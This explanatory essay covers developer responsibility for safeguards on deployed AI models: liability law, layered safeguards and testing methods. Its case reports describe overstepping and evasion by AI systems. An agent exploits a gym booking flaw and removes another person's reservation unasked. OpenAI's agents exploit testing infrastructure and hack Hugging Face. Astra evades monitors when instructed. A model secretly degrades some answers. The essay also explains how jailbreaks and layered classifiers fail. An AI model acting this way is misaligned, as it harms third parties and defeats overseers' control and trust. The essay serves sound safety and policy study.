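# Developer responsibility for the safeguards on deployed AI models: how safeguards are tested and who is liable when they fail

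## What is a safeguard, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

A safeguard on an AI model is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from the model once people are using it. Companies that train powerful models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, add safeguards to stop the models from helping with crimes, harming users or acting outside their instructions. When a safeguard fails, engineers want to know how strong it was and how that was measured, while lawyers want to know who was responsible for preventing the harm and who pays for it. A company may be liable even if its safeguard was strong and well tested, or avoid liability even if it was weak.

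A minor incident in Australia involves most of the elements of this question. In August 2026, the broadcaster ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI assistant to get him into a gym class. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026), the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes much further ahead than the software normally allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reprinted part of the assistant's reply, in which it said that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place. The assistant could not undo the removal, according to a notice from the Australian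 Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency (ASD, 2026).

### The model, the product and the people around them

Andrew's assistant consisted of a model, Claude, which Anthropic trains, and a product, OpenClaw. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output. OpenClaw is software that lets a model take actions on a user's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system that OpenAI assembled from several models, a chat window, web access and other components. A system that can use tools and pursue a goal with little or no human oversight is called an agent.

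A safeguard can be built into the model or into the software that uses it. Anthropic could train Claude to leave other people's reservations alone, and the makers of OpenClaw could have their software stop and ask before it cancels anything.

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to release it, here Anthropic. A deployer is a business that offers others a product or service with a model built into it, and OpenClaw's makers come closest to this. Andrew was the user. One company often fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The roles don't cover the gym, which relied on flawed booking software, or the person at the top of the waitlist, who lost a place despite having no dealings with any AI company.

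Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer of such an open-weight model has no practical way to monitor how people use their copies or to restore a safeguard that someone has removed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a case in which a business builds an agent on an open model, a cloud company hosts it, and the agent harms another firm. The model's developer, the business and the cloud company might each have been able to prevent the harm, and it is not obvious which should pay for it.

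European law uses some of these words differently. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank whose staff work with a chatbot is therefore a deployer under the Act, even if it doesn't offer the chatbot to anyone else. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is a "downstream provider". Andrew, whose use was personal, would be neither a provider nor a deployer.

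### Safeguards and how people test them

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a narrower definition of a safeguard than the one above. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. It divides them into three kinds. System safeguards prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. One example is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.

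Nothing in that scheme fits the gym case well, because Andrew was not trying to extract anything harmful. ASD recommends having a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that involve outside services or other users, and this would have helped him. A definition of safeguards limited to measures against bad actors would exclude this kind of review, so the broader definition is better.

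A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards aim to prevent. Someone who got the assistant to empty the waitlist by posing as the gym's manager would have jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, as the same pose would if it let someone tamper with other people's accounts in every way. A safeguard can also block a harmless request by mistake, as it would if the assistant refused to cancel Andrew's own booking. Testers call this a false positive.

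Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail. A red team for the booking assistant might build a dummy gym website with the same missing check and see what it takes to make the assistant cancel a stranger's reservation. An evaluation is a repeatable test with a measured result. For example, testers could send the assistant the same waitlist request a thousand times on the dummy site and count the cancellations. Red-teaming is better at finding failures nobody had thought of, while an evaluation gives testers a number to compare across versions. Neither method shows much about how far the model contributes to the harm, so testers also try to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A competent programmer could presumably have found the gym's flaw without help, but Andrew had not been looking for it.

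### Three kinds of failure

If Andrew had told the assistant to throw everyone else off the waitlist and it had complied, that would have been misuse, where a user turns the model against other people. Governments worry most about this kind of harm. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a company that releases a powerful system without checking carefully how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, somebody uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. In their example, the culprit could not have done this without the system, or with a properly safeguarded one, but causation will seldom be that clear in real cases.

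A model can also harm its own user. Andrew might have asked for a training plan while recovering from an injury and received one that made the injury worse. The harms alleged in actual lawsuits are far more serious. In August 2026 Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, which allege that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death and mental distress, among other things. In such cases, it may be that nobody intends harm and no single request looks suspicious. A safeguard has to detect something about the user's state over a whole conversation, and a list of forbidden topics is poorly suited to that.

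The gym incident differs from both of these because an agent did something nobody had asked for. ASD classifies it as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts.

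"Nobody asked" needs qualifying, though, because Andrew did want to jump a queue, and moving up a waitlist always moves someone else down. The agent chose the method for reaching a goal he had set, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found the same split across dozens of recent AI breaches. ASD says more cautiously that the user did not explicitly approve the action. How much he is to blame is debatable.

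An AI model can take unrequested actions before a product has any users. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's testing infrastructure and had then hacked Hugging Face, an outside AI platform. Safeguards that screen what customers type don't help in such cases. They would not have helped at the gym either, because a filter for dangerous requests would have correctly allowed Andrew's message.

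### Preventing, showing and paying

Calling a developer "responsible" for a safeguard can mean that the developer must prevent harm, must show that the safeguard works, or must pay when it fails. People arguing about AI companies often switch between these meanings.

The duty to prevent is the simplest, and means building safeguards that work and keeping them working. The duty to show means providing evidence that they work, which the AI Security Institute breaks into steps. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. It lists the safeguards it plans to use and gathers evidence that they are effective, preferably collected or checked by outsiders. It also plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, it uses all of this to argue that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. Engineers in other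 industries would call the result a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The first step shifts the burden from the customer to the developer. Many companies have usage policies that forbid users from, for example, carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The institute asks developers to turn such a rule into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. Even this requirement would not have covered what Andrew's assistant did, since it concerns attacks by users. Somebody would have had to anticipate the problem and write another requirement, such as "the agent must not change other people's bookings".

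A developer can meet one duty and fail another. Suppose a company's model has never harmed anyone, but the company kept no records of its tests. It has prevented harm so far but has shown nothing, so an outsider cannot tell whether the cause was good engineering or luck. Another company might test thoroughly, publish the results and invite critics in, and a month later people are hurt because someone found a jailbreak that none of the tests covered. That company met the duty to show about as well as anyone could, but it did not prevent the harm. Whether it must also pay depends on the liability rule, and reasonable rules give different answers.

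The duty to pay can also lapse when prevention has obviously failed. van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal steals someone's bank login with a model's help, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. In the gym case, the cause was easy to trace, but the loss, a place on a waitlist, was tiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that American courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. A place on a waitlist is hardly even an economic loss, so a claim over it would probably fail.

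### Rules before harm, liability after it

The law holds developers responsible through regulation and liability. Under regulation, a legislature or agency sets in advance the precautions a company must take, checks whether the company takes them, and can penalise a company that does not, even if nobody has been hurt. The strictest form of regulation is licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it develops or releases certain systems. Liability applies after someone has been harmed. That person can sue the company, and if the suit succeeds, the company pays them damages. A regulator's fine punishes the company for breaking a rule but does not by itself compensate a victim.

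The EU is using both routes. Its AI Act lets regulators fine companies. A separate product liability directive, due in December 2026 according to Axios, makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial software.

AI companies can be held liable for harm without a law specific to AI. Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, which covers acts and omissions that wrongfully harm people or their property and already applies to these companies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a British panel of legal experts, reached a similar view of English law in July 2026, concluding that it can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime.

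Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit's *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined*, a standard jury instruction for railway workers' injury cases in American federal courts, describes reasonable care as what "reasonably prudent persons would use under like circumstances". The injured person must normally also show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness. In the gym case, a negligence claim would depend on whether a prudent developer would have foreseen that an agent might tamper with a stranger's booking, and what that developer would have done about it. The same questions could be asked about OpenClaw's makers and whoever wrote the booking software.

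Under strict liability, a defendant is liable regardless of how careful it was. A person who keeps a wild animal, for example, must pay for the damage it does, however good the fence was. If this rule applied to the gym example, Anthropic's liability would not depend on how thoroughly it had tested Claude. The claimant would still have to link the harm to the company being sued.

Product liability is the law on harm from defective products. The Congressional Research Service calls it a leading example of strict liability. The injured person generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the seller was careless. van der Merwe and colleagues think the word "strict" is an overstatement, because product liability mixes several standards, some of them close to negligence, and the mixture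 varies between American states. They seem right about design defects, which are flaws in a product's design that make it less safe than the law requires. Deciding how safe a design had to be involves much of the same argument as negligence, about what a sensible company would have done. The extent to which software counts as a product is also unsettled.

The two routes affect each other. Breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence, and so is ignoring the safety practices of one's own industry. Obeying the regulations usually does not protect a company from liability, since courts tend to treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient. Test records therefore matter to the duty to pay as well as the duty to show. In a lawsuit, the file that a developer compiled for a regulator may be the best evidence that it took reasonable care, or that it knew about a problem and released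 the model anyway.

Each route also has gaps the other can partly fill. Rules written in advance go out of date quickly in a fast-moving field, whereas a court can judge what was reasonable in the case before it. But lawsuits can take years, most settle before judgment, and some harms, such as election interference, do not injure anyone in particular. A company can also cause more damage than it could pay for. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and damages beyond its means give it no further reason to be careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues see real value in tort law, but largely for these reasons they would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two.

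## What safeguards do developers put on deployed models?

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will consider which precautions were available. About six are now available for the most capable models, and they apply to a request in a fairly fixed order. For example, someone might paste in the source code of a gym's booking software and ask the model to find a security flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The same request, word for word, could come from a tester the gym has hired to attack its system or from a thief who wants the members' card details.

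### Checking who is asking

Some safeguards limit who can use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these, and only vetted partners can use it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company kept this split for the November versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic asks applicants to its cyber programme to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Independent researchers can apply too, but only for "Defense" access.

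Google and OpenAI have similar programmes. Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. OpenAI planned to open the advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

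Vetting can give developers information that no filter can get from reading a request. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases of risky security work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The gym's tester, for example, could produce a contract. But vetting fails if an approved employee turns dishonest or a thief steals an approved login, and ordinary sign-up reveals very little about a user. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both new models. The company suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

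### Training the model to refuse

If the gym request comes from an ordinary account, the next safeguard is the model's own training. Developers train a model on requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. Since the model already has to work out what a request means, it can decline only the harmful part, for example by refusing to write the exploit but explaining how to repair the flaw.

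Refusal is only a learned tendency, and it depends on how the request looks. A thief can pose as a security tester, or ask for an exploit in pieces that each look like a programming exercise. Refusals have become more reliable, but Astra still answered about one in twelve requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests.

Astra also refuses a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. This helps because it uses information that isn't in the request, but a security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly assesses as higher risk will have more requests refused.

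### Classifiers and the four categories

Developers add safeguards that don't rely on the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Fable 5's cyber classifiers, for example, work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small detector that uses little compute and examines the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then uses the combined results of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the conversation.

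Developers use two stages mostly because running a second language model on every request would be expensive. Google's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that pairing probes with language-model classifiers gave the best accuracy at low cost, and Google has put such probes into its public Gemini products. The paper also found that probes needed both the right design and varied training data to work across long prompts, multi-turn conversations and deliberate attacks. With GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations.

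To train its classifiers, Anthropic started with examples of harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks that automated red-teamers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders have a use for the activity.

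| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
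| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The exploit for the gym's software falls into the high-risk category, so the classifiers should block it whether a tester or a thief asks for it. Anthropic accepts that this category includes the everyday work of security professionals. Even some prohibited activities, such as evading antivirus software, are a regular part of defenders' work. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers much more than defenders and often appear in real attacks.

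If the user asks only for the flaw and not the exploit, Anthropic wants to allow the search if other widely available models could also find the flaw, and to block it if only a top expert or Fable 5 could. That is sensible, since blocking help that other models already offer achieves little. But the policy must be awkward to apply, because the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The boundary will also move whenever a competitor releases a better model.

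### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin catches borderline cases and also limits what some jailbreaks can achieve, since one that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests within the margin, such as routine defensive work. The severity of a given jailbreak is still a matter of judgement, and Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating it.

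Safeguards with a wide safety margin also block harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and people asking about ordinary health matters often got a weaker model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than people with questions about their lab results.

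Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The wide margin was therefore partly a commercial decision, since it let the company sell the model earlier while biologists bore much of the inconvenience. That seems defensible given the harm a mistake in biology could do, but it means that a high rate of false positives isn't by itself evidence of exceptional caution.

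### Why a good classifier blocks so many harmless requests

Some false positives would occur even without a deliberate margin, because harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand would be harmful.

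Apart from cost, a good reason to use two stages is that the second can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose another classifier, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, examines only the requests that the first one flagged, and the system blocks only those that both flag. The number of harmless requests blocked falls from about 100,000 to about 1,000, while the number of harmful requests stopped falls only from 99 to 98.

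Suppose the developer widens the single classifier's margin so that it catches 99.9% of harmful requests but flags 5% of harmless ones. It blocks about 400,000 more harmless requests and stops, on average, 0.9 more harmful ones. If each wrongful block costs its user a dollar in lost time, the wider margin is worthwhile only if stopping one more harmful request is worth at least about $440,000. It's obviously worth that much to stop a request for help with a biological weapon, but probably not one for help with defacing a gym's website. A developer that uses the same margin for every subject will almost certainly get it wrong for some of them.

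### Sending the request to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a less capable Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. This fallback makes a wide safety margin more tolerable, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer.

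It works differently for deployers, who usually reach the model through an API, which lets their own software send requests. By default, the system blocks the request and returns a reason, but the deployer can write its own fallback or opt in to Anthropic's. If it does neither, its customers may get an unexplained error halfway through a task.

Falling back to a weaker model limits the harm to what that model can do. If the weaker model can also carry out the harmful request, it needs adequate safeguards of its own. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber classifiers on its capability tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

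Users also need to know that the switch has happened. Anthropic at first had Fable 5 secretly give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's output, and the company instead began visibly switching those requests to Opus 4.8, as reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The critics were right, and I think most engineers would agree, because someone who unknowingly receives degraded work may build on it.

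### Watching what an agent does

Andrew's message in the gym incident would have passed all of these layers, and Anthropic excludes anti-bot evasion and purchase automation from the scope of its cyber classifiers. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task running through the API stops. This review is close to the human approval that Australia's cyber agency recommended after the incident.

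Such a monitor depends partly on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The company found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions overall.

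### Reviewing logs, closing accounts and telling the authorities

An attacker who splits an exploit across twenty conversations may get past checks that examine only one conversation at a time. Reviewing the logs later can catch this. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. It says it logs all human access to this data and does not train models on it. OpenAI also uses offline detection, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts.

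Review happens after the model has answered, so it cannot prevent a harmful answer. It can lead to a ban, which stops a careless offender but only delays one who can open another account. Review also faces the base-rate problem: misuse is rare, so most flags are false. A team that receives 100,000 flags, of which 99 are real, cannot read them all, and closing every flagged account would mostly ban innocent users. Developers therefore need stronger evidence for a ban than for a block.

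Developers need even stronger evidence to make a report to the authorities, with some exceptions. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find. Developers have more discretion over most other dangers. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but this commitment concerns weaknesses in the system more than individual users.

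### How much protection several layers add

Anthropic describes its approach as "defense in depth", meaning that several imperfect safeguards together make misuse very difficult. The difficulty depends on whether the safeguards miss the same requests. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one can block a request alone. If their failures are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of what got past the first, they miss 5%. If every request that gets past the first also gets past the second, they still miss 10%.

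Attackers push the figure towards 10% because they look for tricks that get past every safeguard at once. Someone who convincingly claims to be the gym's hired tester might fool both the model and a classifier that reads the same conversation. A third filter that reads the same text may help less than its error rate suggests. Checking the tester's identity or reviewing what the account did last week is more likely to catch what the others missed, because these checks use different evidence.

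How developers connect the layers also affects how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic's classifier checks only the traffic that the probe flags, so it cannot catch a harmful request that the probe missed. If each stage independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the pair would miss 19%. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, and the classifier can then clear many of the harmless requests that the probe flags.

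### Protecting children and people in crisis

A teenager in distress, unlike the thief, may not be trying to get past the safeguards. Blocking is also a poor response to someone who says they want to die, because an abrupt refusal may leave them more alone. Developers therefore use different measures, some of which depend on knowing who the user is.

Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling it out in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when someone uses it. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for minors. An adult it misjudges loses some features unless they verify their age by sending a selfie to a verification company. A teenager who uses a parent's account may still pass as an adult.

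In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice and memory. Parents can also receive an alert if the company's reviewers believe the teenager is in acute distress. These controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager stays on the linked account. Parents who don't know their teenager is struggling are probably the least likely to have set them up.

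Crisis referral applies to adults as well. The model should recognise signs of suicidal thinking, respond with care, and direct the person to a helpline or someone they trust, but it cannot make them call. The signs are also hard to recognise, because the person may change gradually over weeks without sending any single alarming message.

Safeguards are known to be weaker in long emotional conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. A model might refer the user to a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its training should have prevented. Possible remedies include classifiers that follow the whole conversation, prompts to take a break, and switching to a model that handles such cases better. OpenAI says Astra is safer than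 its predecessor when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request, and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently.

Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were worse in some respects than earlier models at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement on child safety. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) of its own chat service. A deployer that builds a companion app through the API writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get this fix. Anthropic says it is working on a training fix for later models.

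### What remains when anyone can download the model

Nearly every safeguard described so far runs on the developer's servers, so people who run their own copies of an open-weight model avoid the access checks, classifiers, fallback, log review and account bans. Age prediction and parental controls are also missing unless whoever runs the copy rebuilds them.

An open model's refusal training is part of its weights, but a user with modest technical skill can remove it with further training. Deployers can add their own safeguards, such as OpenAI's open-weight classifiers, which sort text according to a policy the deployer supplies (*Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*). A cloud company that hosts an open model can also screen traffic and close accounts. These measures protect the customers of businesses that adopt them, but someone who wants to misuse the model can run it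 without them.

The developer's best opportunities come before release. It can train a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible and measure what the copy can do, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in 2025. It can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that an attacker could exploit. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 by filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

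Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can be useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but the knowledge needed to exploit software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

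## How do testers measure whether a safeguard works?

Every safeguard misses some harmful requests, and a developer needs to know how many and which ones. The AI Security Institute's process for showing this, introduced earlier, has five steps. Suppose a developer wants to stop people from using its model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, who the attackers are and what it assumes about them. For example, nobody with little security training and a month to spare should be able to get working ransomware out of the model.
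2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use in the released product. Some details are commercially sensitive, so not everyone involved needs to see all of them.
3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards work, together or one at a time, from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks.
4. It plans regular retests after release, using better methods as they appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the retesting plan are good enough, and writes down why. The institute suggests showing this justification to outside critics and publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

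Test results depend heavily on which attacker testers have in mind, because a safeguard that stops an amateur for a month might stop a professional for only an afternoon. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Knight, Kritz and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming research has often had the wrong priorities, and that testers should work from clear product specifications and from what real attackers might do.

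### Fixed requests and expert red-teaming

The easiest test is to send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report results on shared tests, including how many harmless requests their safeguards block. Without harmless requests in the set, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The harmless requests should also resemble the harmful ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that methods for making vaccines can also help someone produce dangerous viruses. Questions about vaccines therefore make a harder test than questions about gardening.

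Fixed test sets become less useful as models improve. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports how seven chatbots performed on four published tests of mental-health safety. On two of the tests, every chatbot responded safely almost 100% of the time, so the results could not distinguish good safeguards from mediocre ones. On another, the share of harmful answers ranged from 6% to 52%. Developers can also block the exact wording of a well-known attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

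Expert red-teamers can change their approach when an attempt fails. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, experts either work through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far they get with the model's help. But expert time is expensive, and the institute's experts usually test each scenario only once, which is too few attempts to estimate a failure rate.

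The institute therefore tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, and a worrying result leads to one or two weeks of partly manual work. If that also raises concerns, full red-teaming can take several more weeks. An automated test may miss a problem, and then nobody runs the better test that would have found it. The institute regards the reliability of the faster tiers as an open question.

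The most intensive tier can include a human uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, on a harmless stand-in task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for making this kind of measurement central to safety testing. An uplift study shows how much harm a model could add, but it shows how strong the safeguards are only if participants have to get past them. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) similarly separates tests of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and human performance, because each supports different conclusions.

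### Automated search and bug bounties

Programs can try far more attacks than people can. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak components, which can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. Safeguards failed on two of the four main models it tested. On those two, 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attacks worked as universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% and 46% of the expert-guided ones.

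Random search is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. It is more useful for choosing which subjects to examine, because random and expert-guided attacks did best in largely the same subjects. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are powerful but often more complex and expensive. Passing this test is therefore little evidence that a safeguard would withstand them.

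A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, which brings in people with different skills and habits and gives them a good reason to try hard. A developer's own testers don't always have such a reason. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that red-teamers who own shares in the developer may gain from a release and so have a reason to find fewer problems.

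Bounties miss some jailbreaks, because someone with a valuable one may prefer to use it or sell it elsewhere. Anthropic has run a bounty and also paid contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper buys jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for an amateur.

### Simulated users in distress

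Testing how chatbots treat people in crisis requires a different method. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on 106 situations that clinicians wrote involving users aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot refused something or suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. The teenager might accept a refusal in one copy, and keep asking and apply emotional pressure in another.

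Because the copies are identical up to that point, the researchers can estimate the effect of the reply. When the teenager pushed back, the chatbots' failure rate on mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points, an increase that a test ending at the first refusal would have missed.

A second language model graded the conversations against 22 safety criteria. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a relevant reply, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any copy of the conversation, so their overall failure rate is higher than the chance of a failure in a single conversation.

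A simulated teenager who adapts will also write different things to different chatbots, which makes the chatbots harder to compare. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a scripted alternative, in which every model gets the same 25 user messages. Most are about everyday tasks, and signs of distress appear either all at once or spread over the conversation. But a script can't react to the model's replies. In one case, the user asked for help planning a trip after the model had already declined.

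Neither approach involves real people in distress. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated users are approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians rather than teenagers judged how realistic the simulated teenagers were.

### Monitoring after release

Real conversations avoid this problem, but dangerous ones are rare and testers have to find them first. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind a mental-health chatbot called Ash, audited 20,000 of its conversations. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in all but three of those the chatbot had given the user crisis resources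 even though the classifier had missed the risk.

The failure rate varies 250-fold depending on the denominator. Those three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, 0.38% of flagged conversations (a figure the researchers report), and 3.75% of the confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The last figure is the most useful for judging the chatbot as a backup to the classifier.

Monitoring also shows how people express themselves outside a test, including in ways a test designer would probably not think of. One Ash user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours. The classifier missed these references when the user later wrote only in the code.

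### What the measures count

Developers and testers mostly report five measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer | How skilled the attackers were, and often how useful the answer was |
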